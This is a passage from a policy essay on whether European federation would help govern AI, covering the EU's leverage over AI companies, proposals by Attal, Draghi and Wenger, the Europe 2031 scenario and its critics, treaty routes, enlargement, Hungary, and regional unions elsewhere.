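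There is some evidence that AI companies will change their products to keep access to the European market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it a month later with age checks and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. The whole EU should be able to achieve more than Italy did alone. But these changes were easy to make, and it is not yet known whether a leading laboratory would delay an important model by six months to satisfy the AI Office.

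A recall would also hurt Europeans, since many of their companies depend on American AI and have few equally good alternatives. Csernatoni notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2%. The American government could also retaliate. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Europeans to ease their technology rules, and the EU relies on the United States for much of its defence. Virkkunen is trying to reduce this conflict by seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but the Commission has so far failed to persuade President Trump.

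Scarce compute could weaken the EU's position further. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to serve 100 customers, 80 of them outside Europe and 20 in it. If it leaves Europe, a fifth of its chips stand idle and it loses a fifth of its sales, which is much more than a 3% fine. But if demand grows until 130 customers outside Europe would pay nearly the same price, the laboratory can leave, sell all its capacity to them and lose almost no revenue. A threat to close the European market would then have little effect, and Europeans would be competing with everyone else for access.

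This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the shortage will last. Companies are building data centres as fast as they can, and they finance them with the promise of many more customers. A laboratory that left Europe during a shortage would give its rivals a chance to sign up banks and manufacturers that might not return. Some European customers would also outbid those elsewhere. Shortages probably reduce the EU's influence for a few years at a time without ending it.

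The EU would be in a worse position if AI companies no longer wanted to sell their best models. As AI takes over more AI research, a company may earn more in the long run by using its chips to develop the next model than by renting them to customers. It might then keep its most capable system in its San Francisco offices and never sell it in Europe. Because the EU's power over AI comes from deciding what companies may sell, it would have almost no power over a company that sold nothing.

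## The calls of 2025 and 2026 for a federal Europe

In 2025 and 2026 several politicians, writers and think tanks called for some or all EU countries to form a federation. Most of them want Europe to depend less on the United States, which provides much of its defence and most of its best AI. A federal government could borrow heavily to build data centres or send its own troops to guard them, which the EU cannot do by regulating its market. But the best-known plans contain little about governing AI, and the people who have written most about Europe's dependence on American models recommend a coalition rather than a federation.

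### Attal's United States of Europe

Gabriel Attal, who was France's prime minister in 2024, is a centrist candidate in the 2027 presidential election. On 17 September 2026 he proposed a "United States of Europe" in a speech in Reims and in an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Le moment des États-Unis d'Europe est venu* (2026). He argues that only continent-sized powers now have influence in technology, industry and war, and that Russia is attacking Europe's security and China its industry. *Gabriel Attal is running as France's federalist presidential candidate* (Keating, 2026) reports that in the speech he also accused the United States of blackmail and complained that Europe's economy depends on AI models it does not control.

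Attal's proposed federation would begin with eight to ten countries. Euractiv's *Il est temps de construire les États-Unis d'Europe* (2026) reports that they would remove the remaining economic barriers between them, bring their tax rates closer together, write common labour and business laws and create a single capital market. A common treasury would borrow to invest in AI, space, nuclear energy and defence. The countries would sign a founding treaty, and their citizens would directly elect a president to govern in the fields the countries had agreed to share. Attal denies that he wants a European superstate, because each country would keep its army, diplomacy, courts and police.

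In this plan, AI is mainly something to invest in. The president could pay for a large data centre, but national governments would still be mostly responsible for guarding it and responding to attacks on it, as they are in the EU today.

Éric Lombard, a former French economy minister, also wants a small federation, starting with the six countries that founded the Coal and Steel Community. In Le Grand Continent he imagines a Europe in 2050 that has failed to unite. It depends on China for goods and Russia for energy. The United States no longer defends it but sells it digital services at ever higher prices.

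Other federalists would rather reform the whole Union. *Le temps est venu pour une Déclaration d'indépendance de l'Union européenne* (2025), a joint appeal in Le Soir, called for a common defence, a larger EU budget and changes to the institutions.

### Draghi, Wenger and Timbro

Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former president of the European Central Bank, called for "pragmatic federalism" in a speech in Oviedo in October 2025. Countries that were ready would pool their powers in one field at a time, such as defence procurement or semiconductors, and others could join later. His model was the euro, which some EU countries adopted without waiting for the rest. In Leuven in February 2026, he argued that other powers respect the EU in trade, where it acts as a federation, but divide it in defence and foreign policy, where it does not.

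Draghi has often warned that Europe is falling behind in AI, and in September 2025 he urged the EU to pause the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. His federalism does not include a common authority over frontier models. It could also leave gaps, because AI involves several of the fields he would treat separately. For example, the Netherlands might join a group for semiconductors but not one for defence. If Washington then threatened to withdraw military protection unless the Dutch changed their export rules for chip-making machines, the semiconductor group could not replace that protection.

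The investor Albert Wenger proposes a federation with fewer powers over everyday life but much stronger ones over security. His *European Federation Manifesto*, written in April 2025, would put the federation in charge of defence, borders, energy, commerce and disputes between members, and leave members sovereign in everything else. Wenger takes Switzerland as his model and wants the federation to be neutral between the United States and China. Neutrality would be difficult at the start, because 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO and would have to leave it before they had built a replacement.

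A convention would write the federation's charter. Each country would send two to five delegates, chosen by lot from its scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. Nobody who had spent more than three years as a professional politician could take part. These rules would exclude party leaders, but also nurses, farmers and teachers. Wenger does not explain who would ratify the charter.

He does not mention AI either. Members would keep every power not on his list, so the federal government could stop a dangerous training run only if its courts accepted that doing so was a matter of defence or commerce.

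Timbro, a free-market think tank in Stockholm, favours competitive federalism. Under this system, the centre keeps the common market open and performs a few shared tasks, while member states set their own taxes and most rules. The states compete for people and companies, and can copy whatever works elsewhere. Letting states try different policies is a sensible way to find out, for example, whether AI tutors help schoolchildren. It works badly when one state gains from lax rules that harm others. A country that attracted AI companies by not requiring safety tests would collect the taxes, but a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would endanger neighbouring countries just as much.

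Ursula von der Leyen's planned Congress of Europe can discuss reform but has no power to carry it out. Its name recalls the 1948 Congress in The Hague, where several hundred politicians and campaigners called for European unity. That meeting led to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but not to a federation. A more recent attempt also shows how little a consultation may achieve. In 2022 the year-long Conference on the Future of Europe, which included panels of randomly chosen citizens, recommended an end to most national vetoes. The European Parliament asked for a convention to change the treaties, but national leaders did not call one.

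### The argument from dependence

In June 2026, Daan Juijn and seven co-authors, mostly AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, published a fictional scenario running to 2031 that makes the most detailed case that AI dependence threatens Europe. According to the project's website, Europe 2031 (2026), they think the scenario is plausible enough to take very seriously, but they do not offer it as a prediction.

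Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and the United States' at 80%. The American figure is a little higher than Epoch AI's estimates, but the gap is very large either way. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) lists the known and planned AI data centres in Europe and projects that their capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. It projects a world total of about 370 gigawatts by then, so Europe's share would still be only slightly more than 5% after a tenfold increase in its capacity.

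In the story, the American government runs short of compute in 2029 and rations the use of frontier models by country. It puts most of Europe in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve the computing power they supply there. The EU tries to retaliate with trade restrictions, but too few governments vote for them. By 2031 Washington is demanding control of ASML.

Juijn and his co-authors blame institutions more than individuals. They argue that consensus and careful procedure helped Europeans build a union of 27 countries, but that under time pressure the same habits delay hard decisions and make acting early risky for an official's career. In their story, the vote on retaliation fails even though it needs only a qualified majority, which suggests that abolishing vetoes would not be enough.

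An earlier episode in the story is a better argument for federation, although the story does not make this argument. In 2028 the United States presses the Netherlands to cut ASML's exports to China. Other EU countries offer little support, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return. A federal government that controlled export licences could bargain for all its members and compensate the Dutch for lost sales. The Netherlands would have less reason to give in, though the federation would still need a credible defence of its own.

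Juijn and his co-authors recommend a looser arrangement, in which France, Germany and the Netherlands would build a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, alongside their work in the EU. Each country has something the AI industry needs, and together they could demand access to frontier models or demand that the models be safer. They might also mediate between the United States and China. A European federation would take much longer to set up and could not easily include Japan, whose companies supply essential materials and machines for making chips.

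They also want Europe to attract far more data centres in partnership with American companies, expand its robotics industry and help retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### The restriction on Fable

The United States cut off foreign users of two leading AI models in the same week as the scenario's publication. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable, a limited version of the more advanced Mythos, to the general public only that week, according to Newsday (2026). To make sure it complied, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

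The interruption lasted less than three weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

The episode shows that Washington can take a model away from Europeans overnight, without negotiating with their governments. It is weaker evidence that a long cut-off is likely, because the order covered two models from one company, so customers could switch to others, and the shutdown hurt Americans too. But if AI companies learn to check their users' nationality quickly, a future order could shut out foreigners without affecting Americans.

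A federal Europe would have been just as exposed in June unless it had its own comparable models or was willing to withhold something the United States needed. Federation could make both easier, but signing the treaty would not in itself give the ten countries in Attal's plan any more chips.

### Critics of the scenario

One critic, a doctoral researcher who studies how governments make foreign policy on inconclusive evidence, shares the frustration with Europe's slowness but objects to arguing through fiction. A gripping story, she argues, can hide value judgements that writers should defend openly. She describes two other stories she finds equally plausible. In one, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres, neglects international efforts to slow AI down and still depends on American laboratories. In the other, advances in the newest models spread so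 quickly to cheaper ones that losing access to the newest does little harm. She also thinks the scenario treats AI as a contest between countries when the more important conflict may be between a few powerful companies and everyone else.

The scenario's forecast partly answers her concern about speeding up AI. Chip factories are already working close to their limit, so a data centre built in Portugal mostly takes chips that would have gone to Texas. Juijn and his co-authors also take the dangers of AI very seriously, including the possibility of human extinction, and argue that Europe needs bargaining power before it can do anything about them. This is reasonable, but bargaining power over access does little for safety if Europe uses it all to get the newest models sooner.

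Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, concentrates on what the data centres would require. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, Europe hosts 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031, which she calculates as 55 gigawatts. To reach that, Europe would have to almost double its capacity every year for five years. Running continuously, the data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

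Frederike also finds a contradiction between the data centres and the coalition. Canada, Japan and South Korea want the same scarce chips, so Europe would be competing with the countries it hoped to bargain alongside. She doubts that American promises of access would survive a shortage, since in the scenario itself Washington rations compute as soon as supplies run short. Having the data centres in Europe would give governments some leverage, because they could tax the sites or cut off their power. But the American companies running the sites could refuse to supply new models, and the chips would lose value every month.

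Her strongest point may be that the scenario depends on a large and lasting gap between the best models and the rest. She cites an Epoch AI estimate that other developers catch up with new capabilities in three to four months on average. A delay of a few months hardly matters for translating contracts, but it could matter a great deal for a hospital defending itself against hackers with newer models. The gap might also widen if the leading companies use their own AI to speed up their research.

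The Centre for Future Generations produced some of the plans for a European AI laboratory. Its *AI Preparedness* looks for policies that would be useful in five possible futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. Secure government computing would easily pass this test. A federation is harder to judge this way, because it would bring benefits in several of these futures but take so long to create that it might come too late for the fastest one.

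### The case for a loose union

Some people think the EU's slowness protects it. In a series of essays from the summer of 2025, one defender of the present arrangement described the EU as a confederation based on law and broad consent, less efficient than the other large powers but more robust. He traces Europe's rapid progress since the Middle Ages to rivalry among many states that shared a culture, though the same rivalry eventually produced the world wars. He thinks a loose union can prevent war between its members while leaving them free to try different things. He also prefers parliaments elected by proportional representation to winner-take-all systems.

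His argument applies fairly strongly to Attal's directly elected president. A candidate with 51% of the vote could take charge of AI investment in ten countries. If that president ignored the risks of AI, or used it to monitor opponents, all ten would suffer. In today's EU, the same politician would win only one of 27 national governments.

A union that needs broad consent also struggles to do good things quickly, and one member can hold up the rest, as Hungary did over military aid to Ukraine. Such a delay would be dangerous if a model became a threat within weeks. But a loose union can give an institution the power to act quickly for a narrow purpose. The AI Office can already restrict a dangerous model without asking the 27 member governments, which allowed this without forming a federation.

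### Which powers belong at the centre

Economists have a test for whether a central government should take over a task. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates argued that local governments should provide a service, because they can suit it to local wishes, unless central provision is cheaper or the service affects people elsewhere. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore used a similar trade-off to explain how large countries are. A larger country can spread the cost of an army over more taxpayers, but its citizens will disagree more about what the government should do. Their theory implies that a more dangerous world favours larger countries, which fits the timing of the recent calls for federation.

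Suppose ten countries of equal size are considering whether to share four tasks. The invented amounts in this table show what each country would gain or lose, in millions of euros a year.

| Task | Saving from scale | Gain from cross-border effects | Cost of disagreement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of missile attacks | 1,800 | 300 | 400 | 1,700 |
| Decisions to send troops abroad | 300 | 200 | 1,500 | −1,000 |
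| Testing frontier AI models | 450 | 70 | 100 | 420 |
| Rules for AI in schools | 10 | 0 | 80 | −70 |

The figures for AI testing come from an example in which ten countries share a good testing laboratory that costs €500 million a year. Each country pays €50 million instead of €500 million, saving €450 million. If the laboratory finds that a model needs a safeguard that costs €300 million and is worth €100 million to each country, no country would pay for it alone. If all ten split the bill, each would pay €30 million and gain €70 million. The countries would still disagree about how cautious to be, and a shared policy that suits each of them less well appears in the table as a loss of €100 million.

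The test therefore supports sharing some defence and AI tasks and leaving others to national governments. Attal's division of powers looks odd by that standard, because he would keep armies national, although many military systems are much cheaper to share, and merge labour law, on which Danes and Italians may want very different things. He could reply that companies grow faster under one set of laws, and that joint borrowing would achieve some of the savings in defence. He may also have judged correctly that voters would accept a European employment contract more readily than a European army. Wenger's list fits the test better, except that it omits AI.

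A federation of only a few countries offers little advantage for overseeing AI. The EU already shares the cost of testing models among 27 countries, so moving the task to a group of ten would raise the cost for each, and any order to a developer would have a smaller market behind it. A dangerous model could also do harm worldwide, which by Oates's reasoning favours a body much wider than Europe, if countries with very different governments could agree on what it should do.

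The calculation leaves out the danger that a central authority's mistake would affect everyone. The ten countries could reduce that danger by sharing a second laboratory, which would cost each of them another €50 million. If each laboratory independently missed 20% of dangerous models, only 4% would get past both.

### Three legal routes

EU countries that wanted a federation could change the existing treaties, use a procedure for smaller groups within the EU, or sign a treaty of their own.

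| Route | Who must agree | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty revision | All 27 governments, followed by ratification in every country | One country can stop it |
| Enhanced cooperation | At least nine participating countries, usually with the approval of a qualified majority in the Council | It can use only powers the EU already has |
| A new treaty among a core group | The countries that sign and ratify it | It cannot override EU law |

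Treaty revision normally begins with a convention of national and European politicians. Governments then negotiate the final text. If at least 22 of the 27 countries have ratified it after two years and others are having difficulty, national leaders must discuss the matter, but they cannot overrule the countries that refuse. The treaties also let leaders replace unanimity with majority voting in some fields without a full revision. The leaders must agree to this unanimously, any national parliament can object, and they cannot do it for military or defence decisions.

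Enhanced cooperation suits Draghi's field-by-field approach better than Attal's federation. It requires at least nine countries, so Attal's group would fall short with eight. With nine or ten, it could adopt some common business laws but could not create a president. Common taxes would also be difficult. In 2013 eleven countries obtained permission to introduce a common tax on financial transactions, and a decade later they had not agreed on one.

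The procedure has worked better for joint borrowing. In December 2025 national leaders decided to use it for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, so that Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia would not have to share the cost. All 27 member states still had to agree to let the EU budget guarantee the loan.

Attal's founding treaty would follow the last route. The Schengen Agreement of 1985 was made outside Community law by five countries that agreed to abolish checks at their common borders, and the EU later absorbed the arrangement. During the euro crisis, eurozone countries created their rescue fund by a separate treaty, which the European Court of Justice approved in 2012.

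A federation would be much harder to fit alongside the EU than a rescue fund. The EU's limits on subsidies would probably still apply, so the new treasury might need the Commission's permission to finance an AI company. EU countries outside the federation would also worry about being outvoted or blocked. France and Germany together have 34% of the EU's population, so if both joined, the federation's members could vote together to block most laws that the other countries wanted.

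*A New Path for Europe* (2026), in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, proposes a less ambitious way to handle the same differences. It recommends more varied groupings of countries, based on how far each is willing to commit.

### Ratification and public opinion

National constitutions would be a serious obstacle even for a small group. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country could join a European federal state only if the German people adopted a new constitution. The court counted basic decisions on taxing, spending and borrowing among the powers that a democratic Germany must keep. Attal's plan would leave armies to the member states, but that might not satisfy the court, because his common treasury would affect Germany's budget.

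France would probably have to amend its constitution as well. Both houses of parliament must approve the same text, and then either the voters or three fifths of the members of parliament must accept it. French deputies blocked the plan for a European army in 1954, and French voters rejected the EU constitution in 2005.

If each country independently had a 90% chance of ratifying a treaty, all 27 EU members would ratify it about 6% of the time, and all ten members of a core group about 35% of the time. If ratification by any seven of the ten were enough, the treaty would take effect about 99% of the time. This is a good reason to avoid requiring unanimity, but it also matters which countries ratify. A federation without France would be pointless for Attal, and one without Germany would lose the largest economy behind its common debt.

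Federalists often cite polls that show support for European unity. The Spinelli Group's *Le moment européen est arrivé* (2026), a manifesto from a network of federalist politicians, reproduces a Eurobarometer finding from February 2026 that 89% of EU citizens think member states should be more united in facing global challenges. The question did not mention a federation or what people would give up for one. Somebody who wants France and Poland to buy air defences together can answer yes and still oppose a common president.

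Attal must also win an election before he can propose his treaty as head of state. Euractiv reported that an Ipsos poll published in the week of his speech put him at 6% to 15.5% in the first round, depending on who else stood. Édouard Philippe, another centrist, had between 14% and 21%.

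## Whether the European model can be extended to other regions

The European Union began with six members and now has 27, all in Europe except Cyprus, which lies just beyond it. Governments in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Caribbean have set up their own unions, some with courts and parliaments modelled on Europe's, but none has acquired comparable powers. A federation to govern AI that stopped at Europe's borders would leave out the United States and China, as well as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada. To reach further, it would have to admit distant countries or find similar unions to work with.

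### Who may join the EU

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, any "European State" that respects the Union's values may apply for membership. The treaty does not define "European". In 1992 the Commission wrote that the word combined geographical, historical and cultural elements, and declined to draw a border. Applicants must also meet the Copenhagen criteria, which national leaders agreed in 1993:

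1. Stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities.
2. A market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union.
3. The ability to apply the whole body of EU law, and support for political, economic and monetary union.

Negotiators divide EU law into 35 chapters, on subjects such as food safety and public contracts. Every member government must agree before talks on a group of chapters open, and again before each chapter closes. All the member governments and the European Parliament must then approve the accession treaty, and every country involved must ratify it.

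A single EU member can hold up an applicant for reasons unrelated to the membership criteria. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005. Greece blocked it for over a decade because a Greek region is also called Macedonia, and North Macedonia took its current name in 2019 to settle the dispute. France then objected to the way the EU ran its membership negotiations, and Bulgaria raised a dispute about history and language. Talks formally began in 2022.

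Joining the EU normally takes five to twenty years, according to Popova's *What Canada's Associate Membership in the EU Is and Is Not* (2026). She attributes most delays to disagreement about democratic values or to states too weak to carry out EU law. Rich democracies can join much faster. Finland, for example, applied in March 1992 and joined in January 1995. The current candidates are mostly poorer. In November 2026 the Commission proposed accession roadmaps for four of them, Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

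### Morocco and Turkey

King Hassan II of Morocco applied to join the European Community in July 1987, and the Community turned him down within months because Morocco was not a European state. In *Canada is unlikely to really want to join the European Union*, Green (2025) reports that he had trouble tracing this refusal in official documents, and doubts that it would bind the EU today. He points out that many geographers place Cyprus in Asia, and that EU territory already extends to the Indian Ocean, where France has overseas departments. He thinks no legal formality would stop the EU and a distant country from uniting if both really wanted to. That is probably true, but all 27 members would have to agree to remove the word "European" from the treaty and ratify the change.

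Turkey had applied three months before Morocco. The Community accepted that it was eligible, and negotiations began in 2005. Since then the two sides have opened 16 of the 35 negotiating chapters and closed one, on science and research. Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus, whose northern part Turkish troops have occupied since 1974. France and Germany had doubts about admitting such a large country. After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and jailed many of its critics, and in 2018 EU governments declared the talks at a standstill. When the Commission published its latest assessment in November 2026, Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the EU's approach "prejudiced and unfair" in *Regarding the European Commission’s 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026).

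Turkey has about 86 million people, slightly more than Germany, so as a member it would have the greatest weight in qualified-majority votes. Existing members would worry about the voting weight of any large newcomer, including Japan, which has over 120 million people and would be far more useful to an AI union than most current candidates.

### Partial membership, and the offer to Canada

Several countries take part in some of the EU's work without being members. Norway and Iceland joined the single market in 1994, and Liechtenstein in 1995, through the European Economic Area (EEA). All three apply most of the single market's laws and give money to poorer EU countries, but have no vote in the Council. An EU law such as the AI Act applies in Norway only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. Norway can refuse, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement.

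| Arrangement | Example | EU rules the country must follow | Vote on those rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Estonia | All, apart from agreed exceptions | Yes |
| European Economic Area | Norway | Most single-market law | No |
| Customs union | Turkey | Tariffs on industrial goods, and many product rules | No |
| Association agreement | Ukraine | Those listed in the agreement | No |

The lack of a vote can put Turkish factories at a disadvantage. When the EU abolishes tariffs with another country, that country's factories can send goods to Turkey through the EU without paying duty, but Turkish factories do not automatically get duty-free access to that country.

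Canada is the most distant country to have seriously discussed a place in this system. After President Trump threatened Canada with tariffs and annexation, a poll in early 2025 found that 44% of Canadians wanted to join the EU. On 16 September 2026, with Prime Minister Mark Carney in the audience, Ursula von der Leyen suggested making Canada the EU's first "associate member". The Canadian Press' *More than two in three Canadians back EU associate membership* (2026) reported a poll on the idea later that month.

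European governments were less enthusiastic. Germany, France, Italy and Greece objected to the title "associate member" before a summit in Montreal on 30 October, according to Politico reporting cited in *What is Canada's EU "associate member"?* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Some feared that it would complicate relations with Ukraine, which wants full membership, and with Norway and Switzerland, which already have their own arrangements. The final statement instead promised an "ever-closer association", "short of full membership itself". Carney still wants to settle the details by June 2027, according to Euronews' *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027* (2026).

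Canada's arrangement with the EU would be a form of cooperation between governments, whatever its title. Wegner (2026), in *Canada in the EU's Orbit*, points out that calling a country an associate member creates no new legal status. Encompass' *Canada as an 'associate member' of the EU?* explains that the EU treaties allow association agreements, which can be very deep but confer no membership. Popova likewise expects Canada and the EU to keep their sovereignty separate. She thinks the process can move fast because the two already share democratic values and the Canadian state can carry out what it agrees to.

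In the part of the agreement on AI, Canada and the European Union (2026) promised joint work on data centres, models and software. Canada will also take part in EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. This could give Canadian researchers more computing power. But nothing the two sides have agreed gives Canada a vote on the AI Act, or gives the AI Office authority over models sold only in Canada.

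Some people would go further and divide the EU into separate services that any country could join. Elysian's *Yes, let's abolish federal governments* proposes this for trade, borders and defence, and cites the Schengen area, which includes Switzerland but not Ireland. Canada has also joined SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme. This approach suits services that mainly benefit the countries that take part. It would be risky for AI safety, because a country could use the shared data centres but decline the inspections. An AI union could avoid this by offering both only as a package, as the EEA does by requiring Norway to accept single-market rules in exchange for market access.

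### What new members gained

Membership has probably made most new members considerably richer. It is hard to measure by how much, because nobody can observe what Portugal's economy would have done if it had stayed out. *Institutional Integration and Economic Growth in Europe* (2019), by Nauro Campos, Fabrizio Coricelli and Luigi Moretti, estimates the effect with the synthetic control method. For each country that joined between 1973 and 2004, the paper looks for a weighted mixture of non-members whose economy closely matched that country's before it joined. It then uses the mixture's later performance to estimate how the country would have done without membership.

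In this invented example, an equal mixture of two non-members has the same income per person as the new member in the year it joins:

| Country | Income per person on joining | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member A (weight 50%) | 80 | 104 |
| Non-member B (weight 50%) | 120 | 144 |
| Mixture of A and B | 100 | 124 |
| New member | 100 | 138 |

The new member's income ends up at 138 and the mixture's at 124, so the member's income would have been about 10% lower without membership. A real study matches many years of data as well as features such as investment and education, because two economies can easily look alike in a single year.

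Ten per cent is also close to the average that Campos and his colleagues found for the first ten years of membership. The effect varied widely, and Greece was an exception, with lower income than its synthetic twin. The method cannot separate the effect of membership from that of other changes at the same time. Spain and Portugal joined about a decade after their dictatorships ended, and the eastern members had recently abandoned communism, so some of their growth might have come without membership.

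The prospect of membership also affected politics. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of negotiations with eastern candidates because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's treatment of his opponents. Voters removed Mečiar's government a year later. Other causes contributed to his defeat, but the opposition had emphasized the country's isolation. Slovakia joined the EU in 2004 with its neighbours.

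Countries accepted thousands of EU rules largely because they expected access to the common market in return. An AI union with no common market would have to offer something of comparable value. For countries without frontier AI companies, the obvious candidates are access to the best models and a share of the profits.

### Hungary

The EU has much less influence over a country once it has joined. Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. The party wrote a new constitution, filled the constitutional court with its own choices and brought most of the media under the control of its allies. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary had become an "electoral autocracy". Such a country could not have met the Copenhagen criteria for membership, but the EU has no procedure for expelling a member.

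The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its main treaty, but only after the leaders of all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently broken the Union's values. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland's government, which was facing the same procedure, promised to block any penalty, and two offenders can protect each other in this way indefinitely.

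Withholding money worked better because it did not require unanimity. In December 2022 the Council used a new regulation to freeze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds by qualified majority. About €2 billion of this later expired. But Orbán could still bargain with his own veto. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of other funds for Hungary, citing judicial reforms, the day before a summit at which he was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine.

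Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026. Péter Magyar's government took office in May and passed anti-corruption laws at record speed, according to *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (Freund, 2026), an account by a member of the European Parliament who visited Budapest. Hungary also moved to join the European prosecutor's office (The Brussels Times, *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms*, 2026). The EU released the remaining €4.2 billion in October (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026), and in November the Commission approved part of a separate payment of about €10 billion (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

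The frozen money may have helped the opposition by giving Magyar something concrete to promise. But Orbán had governed for twelve years before the freeze and stayed in power for more than three years after it. An AI union could not wait that long, because a member that turned authoritarian might already have copies of the union's models, and withholding funds would not get them back.

### Unions outside Europe

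Most regional unions outside Europe have impressive treaties, and several have more legal authority than they use. The trade shares in this table are rounded figures for recent years.

| Union | Members | Notable power on paper | Usual way of deciding | Share of members' goods trade that is with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | Laws that bind governments, companies and citizens | Qualified majority | 60% |
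| ASEAN | 11 | Binding rulings on economic disputes | Consensus | 22% |
| East African Community | 8 | A customs union and a court | Consensus | 15% |
| African Union | 55 | Military intervention in a member state | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority | 15% |
| Mercosur | 5, not counting Venezuela | A common external tariff | Consensus | 11% |
| Andean Community | 4 | Laws that apply directly, and a court to interpret them | Majority | 8% |

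### The African Union and the East African Community

The African Union, founded in 2002, has a power the EU has never had. Under Article 4(h) of its founding act, it may intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015, during political killings in Burundi, its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians. Burundi's president said he would treat the troops as invaders. African leaders met the following month and decided not to send them without his consent.

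The African Union has been much more willing to suspend governments that take power in a coup, including those in Mali and Niger, which requires little of the other members. Funding is a bigger problem. In 2016 leaders agreed that each country would fund the Union with a levy of 0.2% on certain imports, but years later only about a third of them were collecting it, and foreign donors still paid for most of the budget. A continental AI strategy adopted in 2024 recommends policies but leaves the decisions to governments.

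The first East African Community collapsed in 1977, ten years after Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda agreed to run their railways, harbours, airline and post offices together, as Britain had done when it ruled them. Tanzania and Uganda felt that most of the benefits went to Kenya, which had more industry. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him. After the collapse, the members quarrelled for years over who owned the trains and aircraft.

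Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda re-established the East African Community in 1999, with political federation as the final aim. They set up a customs union in 2005 and a common market in 2010, though governments still often block each other's maize, milk and sugar. They have postponed a common currency from 2024 to 2031. The Community's court also has limited independence. In 2006 it stopped Kenya's chosen members from taking their seats in the regional assembly because Kenya had not properly elected them. Within weeks the governments amended the treaty to make it easier to remove judges.

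Congo joined the East African Community in 2022, while fighting rebels who, according to UN experts, had the support of Rwanda, another member. The Community sent a regional force to eastern Congo that year, but the Congolese government asked it to leave about a year later because it would not fight the rebels. Having both sides of a conflict as members evidently does little to end it if the union has no authority over them.

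### Mercosur and the Andean Community

Latin Americans have been trying to unite since the 1820s, when Simón Bolívar's Gran Colombia joined present-day Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama but soon broke up. Collazo (2023), in *The Latin American Union?*, blames national rivalries and changes of government for most of the later failures. ALBA, an alliance founded by the left-wing leaders of Venezuela and Cuba in 2004, lost Bolivia and Ecuador when conservatives came to power there, and Bolivia rejoined when the left returned. Collazo recommends building a common identity, as the EU tried to do with its flag and anthem. The EU's experience only modestly supports this, since voters rejected the constitution that would have made those symbols official. Governments of left and right have stayed in the EU mainly because leaving would be expensive.

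Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded Mercosur in 1991. They have had a common external tariff since 1995, but each keeps long lists of exceptions. Decisions require consensus and usually take effect only after each country has adopted them in its own law. Trade among the four grew quickly until 1998, when about a quarter of their exports went to each other. Brazil devalued its currency the following January, which made its goods much cheaper in Argentina, and Argentina put up new barriers. Mercosur had no institution that could stop either country. Losurdo (2025) points out in *The philosophies of regional integration* that Mercosur has been more successful in letting citizens of one member country live and work in another.

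Losurdo argues that Mercosur is weak because Latin Americans had won their sovereignty from European empires and saw it as an achievement to protect, whereas European leaders, after two world wars, saw unlimited sovereignty as a cause of their disasters. This probably describes the politicians' views accurately, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Andean Community's members had the same colonial history and created some of the strongest regional institutions outside Europe.

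Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru founded the Andean Community in 1969, and Venezuela joined in 1973. Its common laws apply directly in each country and override national ones. A national judge who is unsure what they mean can refer the question to a Court of Justice in Quito, modelled on the European one. These formal powers go much further than Mercosur's, but governments ignored many of the trade rules. The Community also lost its two richest members. Chile left in 1976 because it wanted fewer controls on foreign investment, and Venezuela announced its departure in 2006 because Colombia and Peru had negotiated trade agreements with the United States.

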